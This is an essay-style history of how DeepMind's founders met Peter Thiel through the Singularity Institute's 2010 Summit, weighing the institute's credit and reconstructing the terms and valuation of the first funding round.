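# The 2010 Singularity Summit and DeepMind's First Investors

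## DeepMind, the Singularity Institute and the question of credit

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, and it is now Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its first large investor was Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of the American entrepreneur Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel in August 2010 through the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit whose staff believed that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and do great harm. The institute invited the two men to speak at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and then personally introduced them to Thiel at a party he gave.

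How much credit the institute deserves for DeepMind's funding depends on whether other investors would have backed the company. If several were ready to, the introduction only influenced whose money DeepMind took. If there were no others, two small favours had a very large effect. The institute's staff thought that superintelligent AI could end in catastrophe, so if they made DeepMind possible, they also deserve some blame for helping to start the kind of company they had reason to fear.

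Imprecise retellings have added to the confusion over credit. A writer on an online forum wrote that DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, replied that the sentence was "moderately misleading" because he had not taken part in the first funding round. The writer then corrected it.

### The founders and their goal

Hassabis, born in London in 1976, was a chess prodigy who at seventeen helped design the video game *Theme Park*. He studied computer science at Cambridge and ran his own games company, Elixir Studios, from 1998 until it closed in 2005. He then did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL), finishing in 2009. In his best-known study from those years, he and his colleagues found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential to memory, also had trouble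 imagining new scenes.

Legg, a New Zealander, came from the theoretical side of computing. He had worked for WebMind, an early AI start-up of the researcher Ben Goertzel, and in the early 2000s the two popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only filters spam. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, turned this into a formula that adds up an agent's scores in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that would choose its actions on the same principle. No real computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never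 ends, but it gave Legg a precise model of a general learner.

The two met in 2009 at UCL, where Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a centre for the mathematical study of the brain. Suleyman, the third founder, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. He had left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked as a consultant on social conflicts.

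DeepMind's founders proposed to build one learning system that could take on almost any problem, drawing ideas from the brain. The company's early programs learned Atari video games of the 1970s and 1980s, among them Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that raise it. The programmers gave them only the pixels on the screen and the score, with no rules of play. The founders wanted the same code to learn many games without alteration, as a small-scale form of generality.

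In 2010 few AI researchers would have called this a sensible goal for a company. The field had promised human-level machines more than once since the 1950s, and funders had twice withdrawn in disappointment. Researchers had learned to pick narrow problems on which they could measure progress. Neural networks, which DeepMind came to rely on, did not have their public breakthrough until a 2012 image recognition contest. In the early 2000s, talking about AGI put a person on what Legg called the "lunatic fringe". The company also had no product to sell. Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories*, a blog post on start-up finance, repeats the judgment that few venture capitalists in 2010 would have considered a company with such extravagant ambitions and no business plan. That judgment dates from long after DeepMind's success, when a story of lonely vision had become attractive to tell.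 It is also a claim about investors in general, so it doesn't settle whether the few willing ones would have been enough to fund DeepMind.

The goal has since become ordinary. Legg, who was still the laboratory's chief AGI scientist in September 2026, disputed claims by the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia that AGI had already arrived, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory from day to day. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he had become the laboratory's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, had taken charge of operations as senior vice president. Suleyman left DeepMind for a post at Google at the end of 2019.

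### The Singularity Institute before 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI then aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" in its name is the hypothetical moment when machines become able to design better machines, after which people could no longer predict progress. The institute at first planned to hasten that moment by building such a machine itself. Within a few years, Yudkowsky came to think that even an extremely capable machine could pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly, and that people might then be unable to stop it. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, its main concern was how to make such a machine safe.

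Thiel began to give the institute money in 2005, the year he and his partners set up Founders Fund. He had co-founded the payments company PayPal and made the first large outside investment in Facebook. In 2006 he, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference that first met at Stanford University and then every year until 2012. The programme mixed futurists with established scientists. Douglas Hofstadter spoke in 2006, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's Peter Norvig in 2007, and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2009. Thiel spoke at three of the first four Summits. The institute sold its old name and the conference, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

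A network of donors, researchers and writers grew up around the institute who took superintelligent AI and its dangers seriously before most of the field did. Legg was on the edges of this network well before he needed an investor. His doctoral work had won a $10,000 prize that carried the Singularity Institute's name. Goertzel, his former employer, spoke at the 2007, 2008 and 2009 Summits, and Hutter, his supervisor, spoke at the 2009 one. Legg also shared the network's concern about AI's dangers, and in 2011 he answered questions about them on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started.

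These older ties complicate the question of credit. Legg had acquaintances who could have put him in touch with Thiel without the events of August 2010, so the introduction made that month seems less necessary. But five years of contact with Yudkowsky's circle may have helped make Thiel willing to listen to a pitch for AGI. If so, the institute contributed more through those years of contact than by introducing Hassabis to him. It is equally possible that Thiel funded the institute because he was already interested in AGI.

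### How a start-up sells shares

A start-up without income pays its staff with money from investors, who receive shares in return. It usually sells shares in rounds a year or two apart, each meant to fund the company until it has something new to show. The earliest money often comes from angel investors, who invest their own money in very young companies. Venture capital firms, which also invest other people's money, tend to follow with larger sums. DeepMind had three main rounds, known as Series A, B and C.

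Most rounds have a lead investor, who studies the company, agrees a price per share with the founders and usually supplies the most money. Other investors often wait for the lead and then buy at the same price. A founder can collect many promises and still have no round, because each promise depends on somebody else investing first. An introduction to a possible lead is therefore much more useful than an introduction to someone who only follows.

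Each funding round creates new shares, so everyone's stake, the fraction of the company they own, shrinks unless they buy more. Suppose the founders hold 800,000 shares and an investor pays £2m for 200,000 new ones, at £10 each. The company now has a million shares and is worth £10m, and the investor owns 20% of it. A year later the company sells 250,000 more shares at £40 each. The first investor's stake falls to 16%, but it is now worth £8m. If the share price had fallen instead, the stake would have shrunk in both percentage and value.

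DeepMind's figures follow this pattern. Startup-Book, which reconstructed the company's ownership from company records, gives Hassabis about 80% at the start. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a reprint from *Business Insider*, gives the holdings around the time of the sale, from an annual return to the British register of companies. Founders Fund had 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares, or 27%. Hassabis had 21%, Suleyman 5% and Legg 4%. The fund owned more than any one founder but less than the three together, who had 31%.

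The same reconstruction gives the sums and dates of the rounds. *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, from the company register Companies House, offers a check on the dates, because British companies must report every allotment (issue) of new shares.

| Event | Date and sum in the reconstruction | Matching entries in the register |
|---|---|---|
| First round | February 2011, £2m | Allotments of 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011 |
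| Second round | December 2011 to February 2012, £15m | Allotments of 28 December 2011, 31 January 2012 and 24 February 2012 |
| Third round | 2013, £25m | Allotment of 2 December 2013 |
| Sale to Google | January 2014, about £400m | New director in a filing of 29 January 2014 |

The dates agree well, except that the reconstruction has no counterpart to the allotment of December 2010. On the same day the company divided its existing shares into smaller ones, as companies often do before selling some of them, so the allotted shares may have been the founders' own. Alternatively, the first investors may have paid in two steps. The list gives no sums, so the £2m, £15m and £25m rest on the reconstruction. Companies House records the December 2013 allotment less than eight weeks before the sale, but the date alone does not show that it was part of the third round, since companies also issue shares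 when employees take up options. This allotment also affects the ownership figures. The last annual return before the sale listed shareholders as of 23 September 2013. If *Business Insider* used that return, every stake was somewhat smaller by January, except for those whose owners had bought some of the December shares.

Reports of the sale price vary. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gives the same price as the reconstruction, Pulse uses $600m, and other press accounts range from $400m to $650m. At Pulse's figure, the Founders Fund shares brought in about $164m.

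By this reconstruction, DeepMind raised £42m in all, less than a twentieth of it in the first round. That small share could still have been decisive, because the investors of December 2011 could only buy into a company that had survived until then. When Hassabis and Legg met Thiel, they had a plan but no registered company. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company was incorporated as Friars 2022 Limited on 23 September 2010, the month after the Summit, and took the name DeepMind on 15 November. Filings that made Hassabis a director and Suleyman the company secretary reached Companies House on 8 December.

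### What would count as a difference

The introduction's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This depends on replaceability, the likelihood that somebody else would have done the same thing in time. Hassabis and Legg might have reached Thiel another way, or another lead investor might have taken his place. The introduction made a material difference only if both alternatives would have failed or served the company noticeably worse. People who disagree about the institute's credit may simply mean different things by "worse".

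The largest effect the institute could have had was on whether DeepMind got funded at all. Without a first round, the founders might have stayed in academic research or joined a company that already had a laboratory. DeepMind owes its existence to the institute only if every other source of funding would have refused.

A weaker claim concerns how much money DeepMind raised at first. Angel investors might have put together a few hundred thousand pounds instead of the roughly £2m that the first round raised. Suppose one researcher costs £100,000 a year, including salary, office and computers. Then £2m pays for ten people for two years, while £300,000 pays for three people for one year, and those three would have much less to show when they asked for a second round. The gap in funding could then widen, or a generous later investor could close it.

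If the search for investors had taken another six or twelve months, DeepMind would have ended up with the same backers but might have lost some of its early recruits. The delay could also have helped it raise money. After the neural-network results of 2012, large technology companies began to compete for people in the field, which made investors easier to persuade, though it also made researchers harder to hire.

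Investors offering the same sum can differ on the price per share, the size of the stake, seats on the board, and what they expect the company to do. For DeepMind the expectations may have mattered as much as the price, since an investor who wanted a product within a year would have pulled the researchers away from AGI. According to Startup-Book, Hassabis later said that he had always resisted pressure from investors to move the company to Silicon Valley.

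## The 2010 Singularity Summit and the meeting with Peter Thiel

### Legg's ties to the institute

DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through people Legg had known for up to ten years. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and gave a talk that year at WebMind, Goertzel's start-up, where Legg was working. Goertzel had already met Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky was a teenager. In *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, Goertzel recalled that the teenager believed nobody else alive was clever enough to build AGI.

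Legg then went to Switzerland for his doctorate. His 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is mostly mathematics, but towards the end he discusses what a machine far more intelligent than people might do with its power, which was also the institute's subject. The thesis won the institute's prize, so people in that circle already knew his work when he spoke at their conference.

By the end of 2009, Legg was arguing with some of them in public. In a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the institute, objected in the comments that people with comparable knowledge disagreed with Legg, so Legg needed a good explanation for being that confident. He cited Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who thought the estimates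 were badly wrong. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. Legg also told another reader that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared colleagues would label them cranks. The Summit was one of very few places where people in that position could discuss AGI openly.

It is less clear who got the two men onto the 2010 programme. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article on the rivalries behind the AI industry, traced the slots to an old acquaintance between Yudkowsky and one of Hassabis's colleagues, who must be Legg. The full text, reprinted by ABS News Service as *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), says "he snagged them speaking spots at the conference", where "he" could be Yudkowsky doing a favour or Legg asking for one.

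The organisers may not have needed much persuading, since a neuroscientist who wanted to build AGI suited that year's theme well. In their press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), the institute's president, Michael Vassar, said the conference would shift its focus to neuroscience and ways of enhancing human intelligence.

### What Hassabis and Legg said on stage

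The Summit took place on Saturday 14 and Sunday 15 August 2010 at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco. The press release promoted Ray Kurzweil, the magician and professional sceptic James Randi, and Irene Pepperberg, who studied the intelligence of parrots. It named eleven speakers, but not Hassabis or Legg. The conference archive, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, lists twenty talks and one panel, including talks by both men. Hassabis spoke on "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", and Legg on "Universal measures of intelligence". Legg also joined Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby on the panel, which was about narrow and general intelligence.

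Two days before the conference, Hassabis had explained his argument in The Kurzweil Library's interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain" when designing AGI, but he didn't want to copy it cell by cell. He wanted to find out which algorithms the brain uses, then write programs that do the same job in a way that suits silicon chips. He thought the main gap was between perception and concepts. A program could learn to recognize an image, but there was no good method for getting from images to an abstract idea such as a city, or to how heavy something is. He and his colleagues at UCL were studying that step with brain scans and recordings from single cells.

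This put him at odds with Kurzweil, the star of the conference, who told the audience that people were only two decades from fully modelling and simulating the human brain. Hassabis thought that anyone trying to reach AGI by detailed simulation was at least fifty years away. He was more hopeful about his own approach, and told The Independent for *Revenge of the nerds*, its feature on the Summit, that he expected "amazing breakthroughs by 2020".

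Legg's talk grew out of the measure of intelligence he had worked out with his supervisor. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and built their formula from what these had in common:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent being tested and μ is one environment, such as a maze, a game or a puzzle. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate the environment. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The sum includes every environment a computer could simulate.

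Nobody can calculate this sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no general method exists for finding the shortest program. At the Summit, Legg presented a practical substitute called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. An audience member described the test three days later in a blog post, Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), and called Legg's talk the most interesting of the conference. The test automatically ran a program through more than a thousand environments and scored it. Legg had tried it on Monte-Carlo AIXI, a program that approximates the ideal agent AIXI by sampling possible futures at random.

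The blogger also doubted whether the test was fair. Legg would not say exactly which environments he had used, because that would take a fifty-page paper, and he admitted he had done much of the work in the previous week. Without the list, nobody could tell whether he had chosen environments that happened to suit his program. As reassurance, Legg said that different subsets of the test gave similar results, and that a person who tried a small part of it found some environments easy, some very challenging and some incomprehensible. The blogger worried more that someone with enough computing power might use such a test to breed programs, keeping the high scorers of each generation, and end up with a superhuman intelligence that was "almost certainly unfriendly to humans".

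That remark is typical of the audience, whose sense of urgency Hassabis did not share. He told The Independent that he was interested in the singularity but was not a "singularitarian", and that he found the whole idea "a bit Californian". He said researchers were so far from building anything dangerous or sentient that they needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. A LessWrong post, *Book review*, quotes a biographer's later judgment that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Any standing the founders had with the institute came mostly from Legg, who had an AGI forecast, a record of worrying about the outcome and old friends on the programme.

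Neither the interview nor The Independent's feature mentions a company. Both describe Hassabis as a UCL neuroscientist, although he told The Independent that he wanted to create a laboratory where computer scientists and neuroscientists would work together.

### The evening at Thiel's house

On the evening before the talks, the speakers and other guests gathered in a large apartment in San Francisco's Marina district. The Independent's reporter, who was there, wrote that the apartment was Thiel's and had been borrowed for the evening. Vassar hosted, and told the reporter that in the future either robots would kill everybody or people would never have to die. The guests included Goertzel and Steve Mann, an inventor who wore computerized glasses and went by "the world's first cyborg". The reporter did not mention Thiel being there or any conversation between him and Hassabis.

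This account of the meeting with Thiel comes from the *New York Times* article, as reprinted by ABS News Service. Hassabis, then 34, arrived at a cocktail party at Thiel's townhouse and saw a chessboard in the living room, which overlooked the Palace of Fine Arts. Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Hassabis assumed that many of the guests would be seeking money from Thiel, so he decided not to ask for any and wanted only to get a second conversation.

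Hassabis talked about chess instead. Thiel was a keen player, and Hassabis had once ranked second in the world among players under fourteen. He told Thiel there was a deep tension between the bishop and the knight. Chess manuals rate both pieces at about three pawns. A bishop can cross the board in one move, but it can never leave the colour of square it starts on. A knight moves only a short distance, but it jumps over other pieces and can eventually reach every square. Bishops therefore tend to be stronger on an open board and knights on a crowded one, so a good player has to judge which kind of position is coming. It was a clever choice because even a casual player can follow the subject, yet it gives strong players plenty to argue about.

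Thiel liked it and invited the group back the next day, when they pitched their company to him in his kitchen.

The date of this conversation affects how much the conference talks could have influenced Thiel. The Palace of Fine Arts is in the Marina district, so the *Times* and The Independent were probably describing the same home and perhaps the same evening. If so, Hassabis met Thiel on Friday 13 August and pitched to him on Saturday morning, the day he was due to give his talk. Thiel would then have invited him back without having heard either man speak at the conference, and the talks would have done little beyond getting the speakers into the party. But Thiel may have held a second party later in the weekend, in which case he could have heard the talks first, or at least heard about them.

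### The accounts and their witnesses

Most of the published information about the evening comes from Hassabis and Yudkowsky. Metz and his co-authors interviewed more than eighty people for their article, but Hassabis is the only participant they quote on the party. Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) retold their story and added remarks Hassabis made at a 2017 talk. The reporter who wrote the *Times* profile of Yudkowsky interviewed him several times.

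The most detailed book on the company is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which Penguin Random House (2026) published in March 2026 and advertises as based on "unprecedented access". In announcing a conversation it hosted between Mallaby and Hassabis, the debate organizer Intelligence Squared mentioned hundreds of hours of interviews with Hassabis and his inner circle, as well as rivals and detractors. Millicosm's *Book Review*, a post on a personal blog, summarizes Mallaby's account of the meeting.

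| Account | What happened | Likely witness |
|---|---|---|
| The Independent, 2010 | A reception at Thiel's apartment, with no report of the meeting | The reporter, who was there |
| Hassabis's 2017 talk, in Business Insider India | Thiel decided to invest at the first pitch | Hassabis |
| *New York Times*, 2023, in ABS News Service's reprint | Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, who invited the group back | Hassabis, perhaps others |
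| *New York Times* profile, in DT Next's reprint | Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel | Yudkowsky |
| Mallaby, 2026, in Millicosm's summary | Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel | Hassabis and his circle |

Every account that names an introducer names Yudkowsky, and the evidence is stronger because both sides tell the story. Hassabis gains nothing by sharing credit with a man whose movement he never joined. Yudkowsky has a reason to keep quiet about it, since he now describes the heads of AI companies as mad scientists, "every last one of which should be shut down". But the story also makes Yudkowsky a more important figure in the history of AI, and the profile's author uses it for that purpose. The two *Times* pieces may not be independent either, because the later one's account of the introduction could have come from the earlier one.

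Accounts differ about who was there. In the 2023 article, Yudkowsky introduces only Hassabis, and "the three" founders make the pitch the next day. Business Insider India names the third as Mustafa Suleyman. In Millicosm's summary, only Hassabis and Legg travel to America to look for money, and Yudkowsky introduces them together. Suleyman gave no talk at the Summit. He may have come anyway, or the *Times* reporters may have assumed that all three founders took part. The discrepancy matters little for the question of credit, because Hassabis did the talking at the party in the only version that includes the conversation.

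Accounts also differ on how well Hassabis already knew Yudkowsky. Metz and colleagues wrote that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky before the Summit. According to Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the event itself. If so, Yudkowsky had only just met Hassabis when he introduced him to Thiel, and could hardly have vouched for him from experience, though he could have vouched for Legg.

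No account gives the length of Hassabis's conversation with Thiel at the party, but his plan to use one chess remark to earn a second meeting makes sense only if he expected a short conversation. When Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting", he was referring to his first pitch, which took place the following day, so his statement is consistent with the party having led only to a second meeting.

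Some press accounts contain small errors. Business Insider India described Hassabis as a chess master who had won several world championships, but those championships, five of them by The Kurzweil Library's count, were in a contest that combines many different games. The Independent described an apartment borrowed from Thiel, while the *Times* described Thiel's own party. If the institute was the real host, it controlled the guest list.

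Neither *Times* piece quotes Thiel on the evening. He is the only person who could say whether Yudkowsky's introduction made him listen more closely.

### A year of preparation

"I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis told the *Times*. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and thought the game would be his "unique hook". He had therefore picked out Thiel as an investor long before anyone introduced them, without any prompting from the institute.

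If "a year" is literal, the plan dates from the summer of 2009, which is early. Hassabis finished his doctorate and met Legg that year, so he would have chosen his investor at about the time he found his co-founder. But he was speaking thirteen years later and had every reason to polish the story, so "a year" may mean several months.

By the autumn of 2009, Thiel was an obvious investor to approach. At that year's Summit, in New York, he gave a talk, joined a panel on venture capital and shared another with Yudkowsky. According to a report in The New Atlantis, Thiel said on the second panel that he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he learned of the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Legg's supervisor, Hutter, spoke at the same conference. Anyone who followed these events, as Legg did, and wanted to start an AGI company could see that Thiel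 was a rich investor who took the singularity seriously and was already funding the institute's work.

The founders' year of preparation can support either side of the argument about credit. They had planned for so long to win over one man that they would probably have looked for another way to reach him if the Summit had turned them down. But if they'd had an easier way, they would presumably have used it during that year. That they waited for the Summit suggests it was the best route they had.

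### The invitation and the handshake

The institute helped DeepMind in two ways that most retellings conflate. It gave Hassabis and Legg places at the Summit, which got them invited to Thiel's home. Yudkowsky then introduced them to Thiel in person.

The handshake looks like the easier of the two to replace. Hassabis was already in Thiel's living room, which had a chessboard in it, and he had come with something to say about chess, so he could have approached Thiel himself. Legg also knew other people who could have made the introduction, including Goertzel, if the reception reported in The Independent was the same party. Vassar, the evening's host, had moderated Thiel's panel the year before and would have been an obvious person to ask.

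Thiel would have had to decide quickly whom to listen to at a party full of people who wanted his money, and Yudkowsky's introduction might have set Hassabis apart. Thiel had been funding Yudkowsky's institute for five years, so he presumably respected Yudkowsky's opinion on who was serious about AI. The effect would have depended on what Yudkowsky told him, which no account records. Recommending Hassabis as one of the best people working on AGI would have helped him raise money much more than mentioning that he played chess.

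The invitation to Thiel's home would have been harder to get another way, at least that August. According to MIRI, the Summit regularly drew more than 800 people, most of whom bought tickets. A ticket would not have helped the founders much, because Thiel isn't among the speakers listed for 2010 and the useful part of the weekend took place at his home. According to the *Times*, Hassabis and Legg's speaking slots ensured that they would be invited there.

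Even so, the institute may not have needed to invite both men. Legg had a strong claim to a place on merit, since he had written a prize-winning thesis on machine intelligence and gave a talk that at least one listener liked best. The real favour may have been Hassabis's slot, but Legg, as a speaker, could perhaps have brought him to the party anyway.

The handshake was Yudkowsky's act alone and took about a minute. The invitation depended on the whole institute, including Vassar and the others who ran the conference, and on the years of contact with Thiel that made it possible to use his home for the evening. The institute could also have repeated the invitation. Thiel spoke at the next Summit, in New York in 2011, so if Hassabis and Legg had missed the party in San Francisco, they could have tried the same approach about a year later.

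## Founders Fund's first investment: the sum, the price and the terms

### The pitch and the wait

The founders pitched to Thiel in his kitchen the day after the party. Their scientific case was presumably the argument Hassabis made on stage that weekend for borrowing the brain's algorithms without copying its cells. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, Hassabis compared copying the brain's physical networks to taking a computer apart and studying its transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He also rejected symbolic AI, the attempt to write down all the rules by which a person thinks, because he believed the mind was too subtle for that. As an example of a method worth borrowing, he said that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, and that a program could learn by replaying its own. DeepMind's Atari programs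 later did this.

According to Hodson, Hassabis's opening slide at the August 2010 summit showed a blue swirl and the word "DeepMind", the first public appearance of the name.

DeepMind had no income and no program to show investors. Hassabis had no product in mind that might earn them a return, according to *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a Blockworks newsletter column that draws on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. One prominent AI researcher told him that his idea for solving intelligence was "just nonsense". Hodson reported that by the time of the sale to Google, Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games, but nothing suggests that he offered Thiel such a plan in 2010.

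The founders also could not say when the work would be finished. Legg had publicly given 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI. A venture capital fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money, so even if Legg was right, AGI would arrive too late for the investors in Thiel's fund. They could profit only if someone bought the company or its shares before it reached its goal.

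The deal took more than six months to complete, although Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel decided at the first pitch. Blockworks, following Mallaby, dates the investment to December 2010, four months after the pitch, and the company did not issue most of the new shares until the end of February. Some of that time went on setting up a company that could sell shares. But Hassabis also said in the same remarks that Thiel doubted anyone could build a big technology company outside Silicon Valley, and that "eventually we convinced him" otherwise. Thiel may have liked the idea at once and hesitated over the location for weeks afterwards. A promise in August gave the founders much less security than a signed agreement, and they went on courting other investors.

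### One sum in two currencies

Sources give three figures for the investment. The *New York Times* put it at about $2.25m, according to Business Insider India. Blockworks, citing Mallaby, gives $2.3m. Hodson gives £1.4m.

The pound averaged about $1.56 in December 2010, when the parties seem to have made their agreement, and stood at about $1.61 in late February 2011, when the company issued the shares.

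| Reported sum | At $1.56 to the pound | At $1.61 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| $2.25m | £1.44m | £1.40m |
| $2.3m | £1.47m | £1.43m |

Three of the four results round to £1.4m, and the fourth misses by about £20,000. $2.25m also rounds to $2.3m, so the three figures almost certainly refer to one payment of about $2.25m.

The reporters' agreement has some value as evidence because they had different sources. Hassabis spoke to the *Times* and at great length to Mallaby. He refused several requests from Hodson, who relied on 25 other people, including current and former employees and investors, most of them anonymous.

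Hodson also reported that DeepMind raised a total of £2m at this stage, the same figure as in Startup-Book's reconstruction. On these figures, Founders Fund supplied 70% of the first round, and the other investors, including the British angel investor David Gammon, supplied about £600,000 between them. The 70% is less certain than the fund's £1.4m. The reconstruction gives every round in whole millions, so its £2m could be anything from £1.5m to £2.5m, which would put the fund's share between 56% and 93%, still most of the round. But Hodson gave Thiel's contribution to the nearest hundred thousand, and if he was as precise about the total, 70% is about right.

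### How much of the company the money bought

According to Mallaby, as reported by Blockworks, Founders Fund received "nearly half of DeepMind" for its $2.3m. The company register offers a way to check this. Every British share has a nominal value, a token face value unrelated to the price an investor pays. When a company issues shares, it reports the total nominal value of all its shares to the register. If all the shares have the same face value, the change in that total shows how many new shares there are for each old one.

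According to Companies House, DeepMind's share capital was £280.00 after the allotment of 22 December 2010 and £638.38 after the allotment of 25 February 2011. The company therefore issued shares with a face value of £358.38 in February, more than the total it had issued before.

The December allotment could have been either the founders' own shares or a first instalment for the investors. By these totals, the February issue was much larger. Gammon became a director two days before it, and the company filed new articles of association, its internal rulebook, with the share paperwork. Companies normally rewrite their articles when outside investors come in. The investors therefore probably got their shares in February, and the December date Mallaby gives is probably when Founders Fund committed to investing.

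If the investors took all the February shares and paid the same price for each, ownership of the company afterwards looked like this:

| Holder | Face value of shares | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and any other earlier holders | £280.00 | 44% |
| Founders Fund, at 70% of the round | £250.87 | 39% |
| Other first-round investors | £107.51 | 17% |

So the outside investors together had more than half of DeepMind, and Founders Fund alone had about two-fifths. That is lower than Mallaby's "nearly half", but there are two possible explanations. Mallaby may have counted only the shares held by the fund and the founders, of which the fund had 47%. That would make sense if the other investors had not yet signed in December. Alternatively, the round may have been smaller than £2m. If it was £1.65m, the fund's £1.4m was 85% of the money and bought 48% of the company.

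Pulse's figures for the shareholdings around the time of the sale give almost the same proportion. Founders Fund held 27% of the company, which was 47% of the combined stake of the fund and the three founders. Later rounds shrink every existing stake by the same fraction, so this proportion would have stayed constant if neither the fund nor the founders had bought or sold shares after February 2011.

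The match is probably partly luck, because the fund seems to have bought more shares later. Pulse estimated that the fund's holding brought in $164m, which is 73 times the original $2.25m. But Hodson reported that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000%, or 51 times their money. If both numbers are roughly right, the first investment alone cannot account for the whole holding. The best estimate of the fund's first stake is still between about 40% and 50%, and the lower end fits more of the evidence.

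### The valuation and what it implies

If £2m bought 56% of DeepMind, the whole company was worth about £3.6m after the investment, including the £2m in cash. The investors therefore valued everything the founders brought, including their plan and future work, at just under £1.6m. Mallaby's figures of $2.3m for nearly half the company imply a similar valuation of about $5m, or a little over £3m. Google bought the company three years later for more than a hundred times as much.

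DeepMind's founders gave up more than half of their company in their first large share sale, whereas founders commonly give up a fifth to a third. If a rival investor had valued their stake at £3.1m, twice the valuation they got, the same £2m would have bought 39% of the company and left them with a majority.

Hassabis was a capable negotiator with a strong scientific reputation, so the obvious explanation for the terms is that he had no rival offer to use against Thiel. Blockworks quotes Mallaby as saying that "there was no other capital available." Mallaby also writes that if the founders had refused to humour "wacky investors", they might have raised nothing. A company with several willing lead investors does not usually sell on such terms, so they are the best evidence from the deal itself that the introduction to Thiel mattered.

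The size of the investors' stake is weaker evidence than it looks that few people would fund the company. Risk lowers a price even when investors compete, and this company had no product and a goal that most specialists thought foolish. The founders also chose how much to raise. At the same valuation, they could have raised £300,000 and kept about 84% of the company. Instead they asked for £2m, which was more than the company was valued at before the investment, so the investors ended up with the larger share. Perhaps the founders needed that much to hire researchers. If so, the size of the stake reflects how expensive their plan was as well as how few people would pay for it.

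Mallaby also wrote his sentence after spending many hours with Hassabis and his colleagues. It cannot be literally true, since Gammon and others did put money in. It is more plausible that in the autumn of 2010 the founders knew of nobody else who would lead a £2m round for pure research.

### The board seat and the argument over London

Founders Fund put Luke Nosek, one of its partners and a co-founder of PayPal, on DeepMind's board. Companies House received notice of his appointment on 11 April 2011. The seat gave the fund a say in large decisions and early notice of any trouble.

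DeepMind later told Pulse that "the founders always held a board majority", but the register lists Hassabis as the only founder on the board in 2011, alongside the investors Nosek and Gammon. Suleyman was company secretary, which is a separate post, and Legg had no registered post. Filings from January 2012 record Suleyman and Legg as directors, which gave the founders three of the five seats. DeepMind's statement could still be true of votes, since a company's articles can give one director extra votes. Otherwise, the two investors could have outvoted Hassabis for most of DeepMind's first year in business.

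Thiel also wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and "maybe not even outside of the West Coast". That may be an exaggeration, since Pulse lists the Swedish company Spotify among Thiel's profitable early investments, but he did have doubts about London. According to a review of Mallaby's book in the newsletter AI Book Review, Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia.

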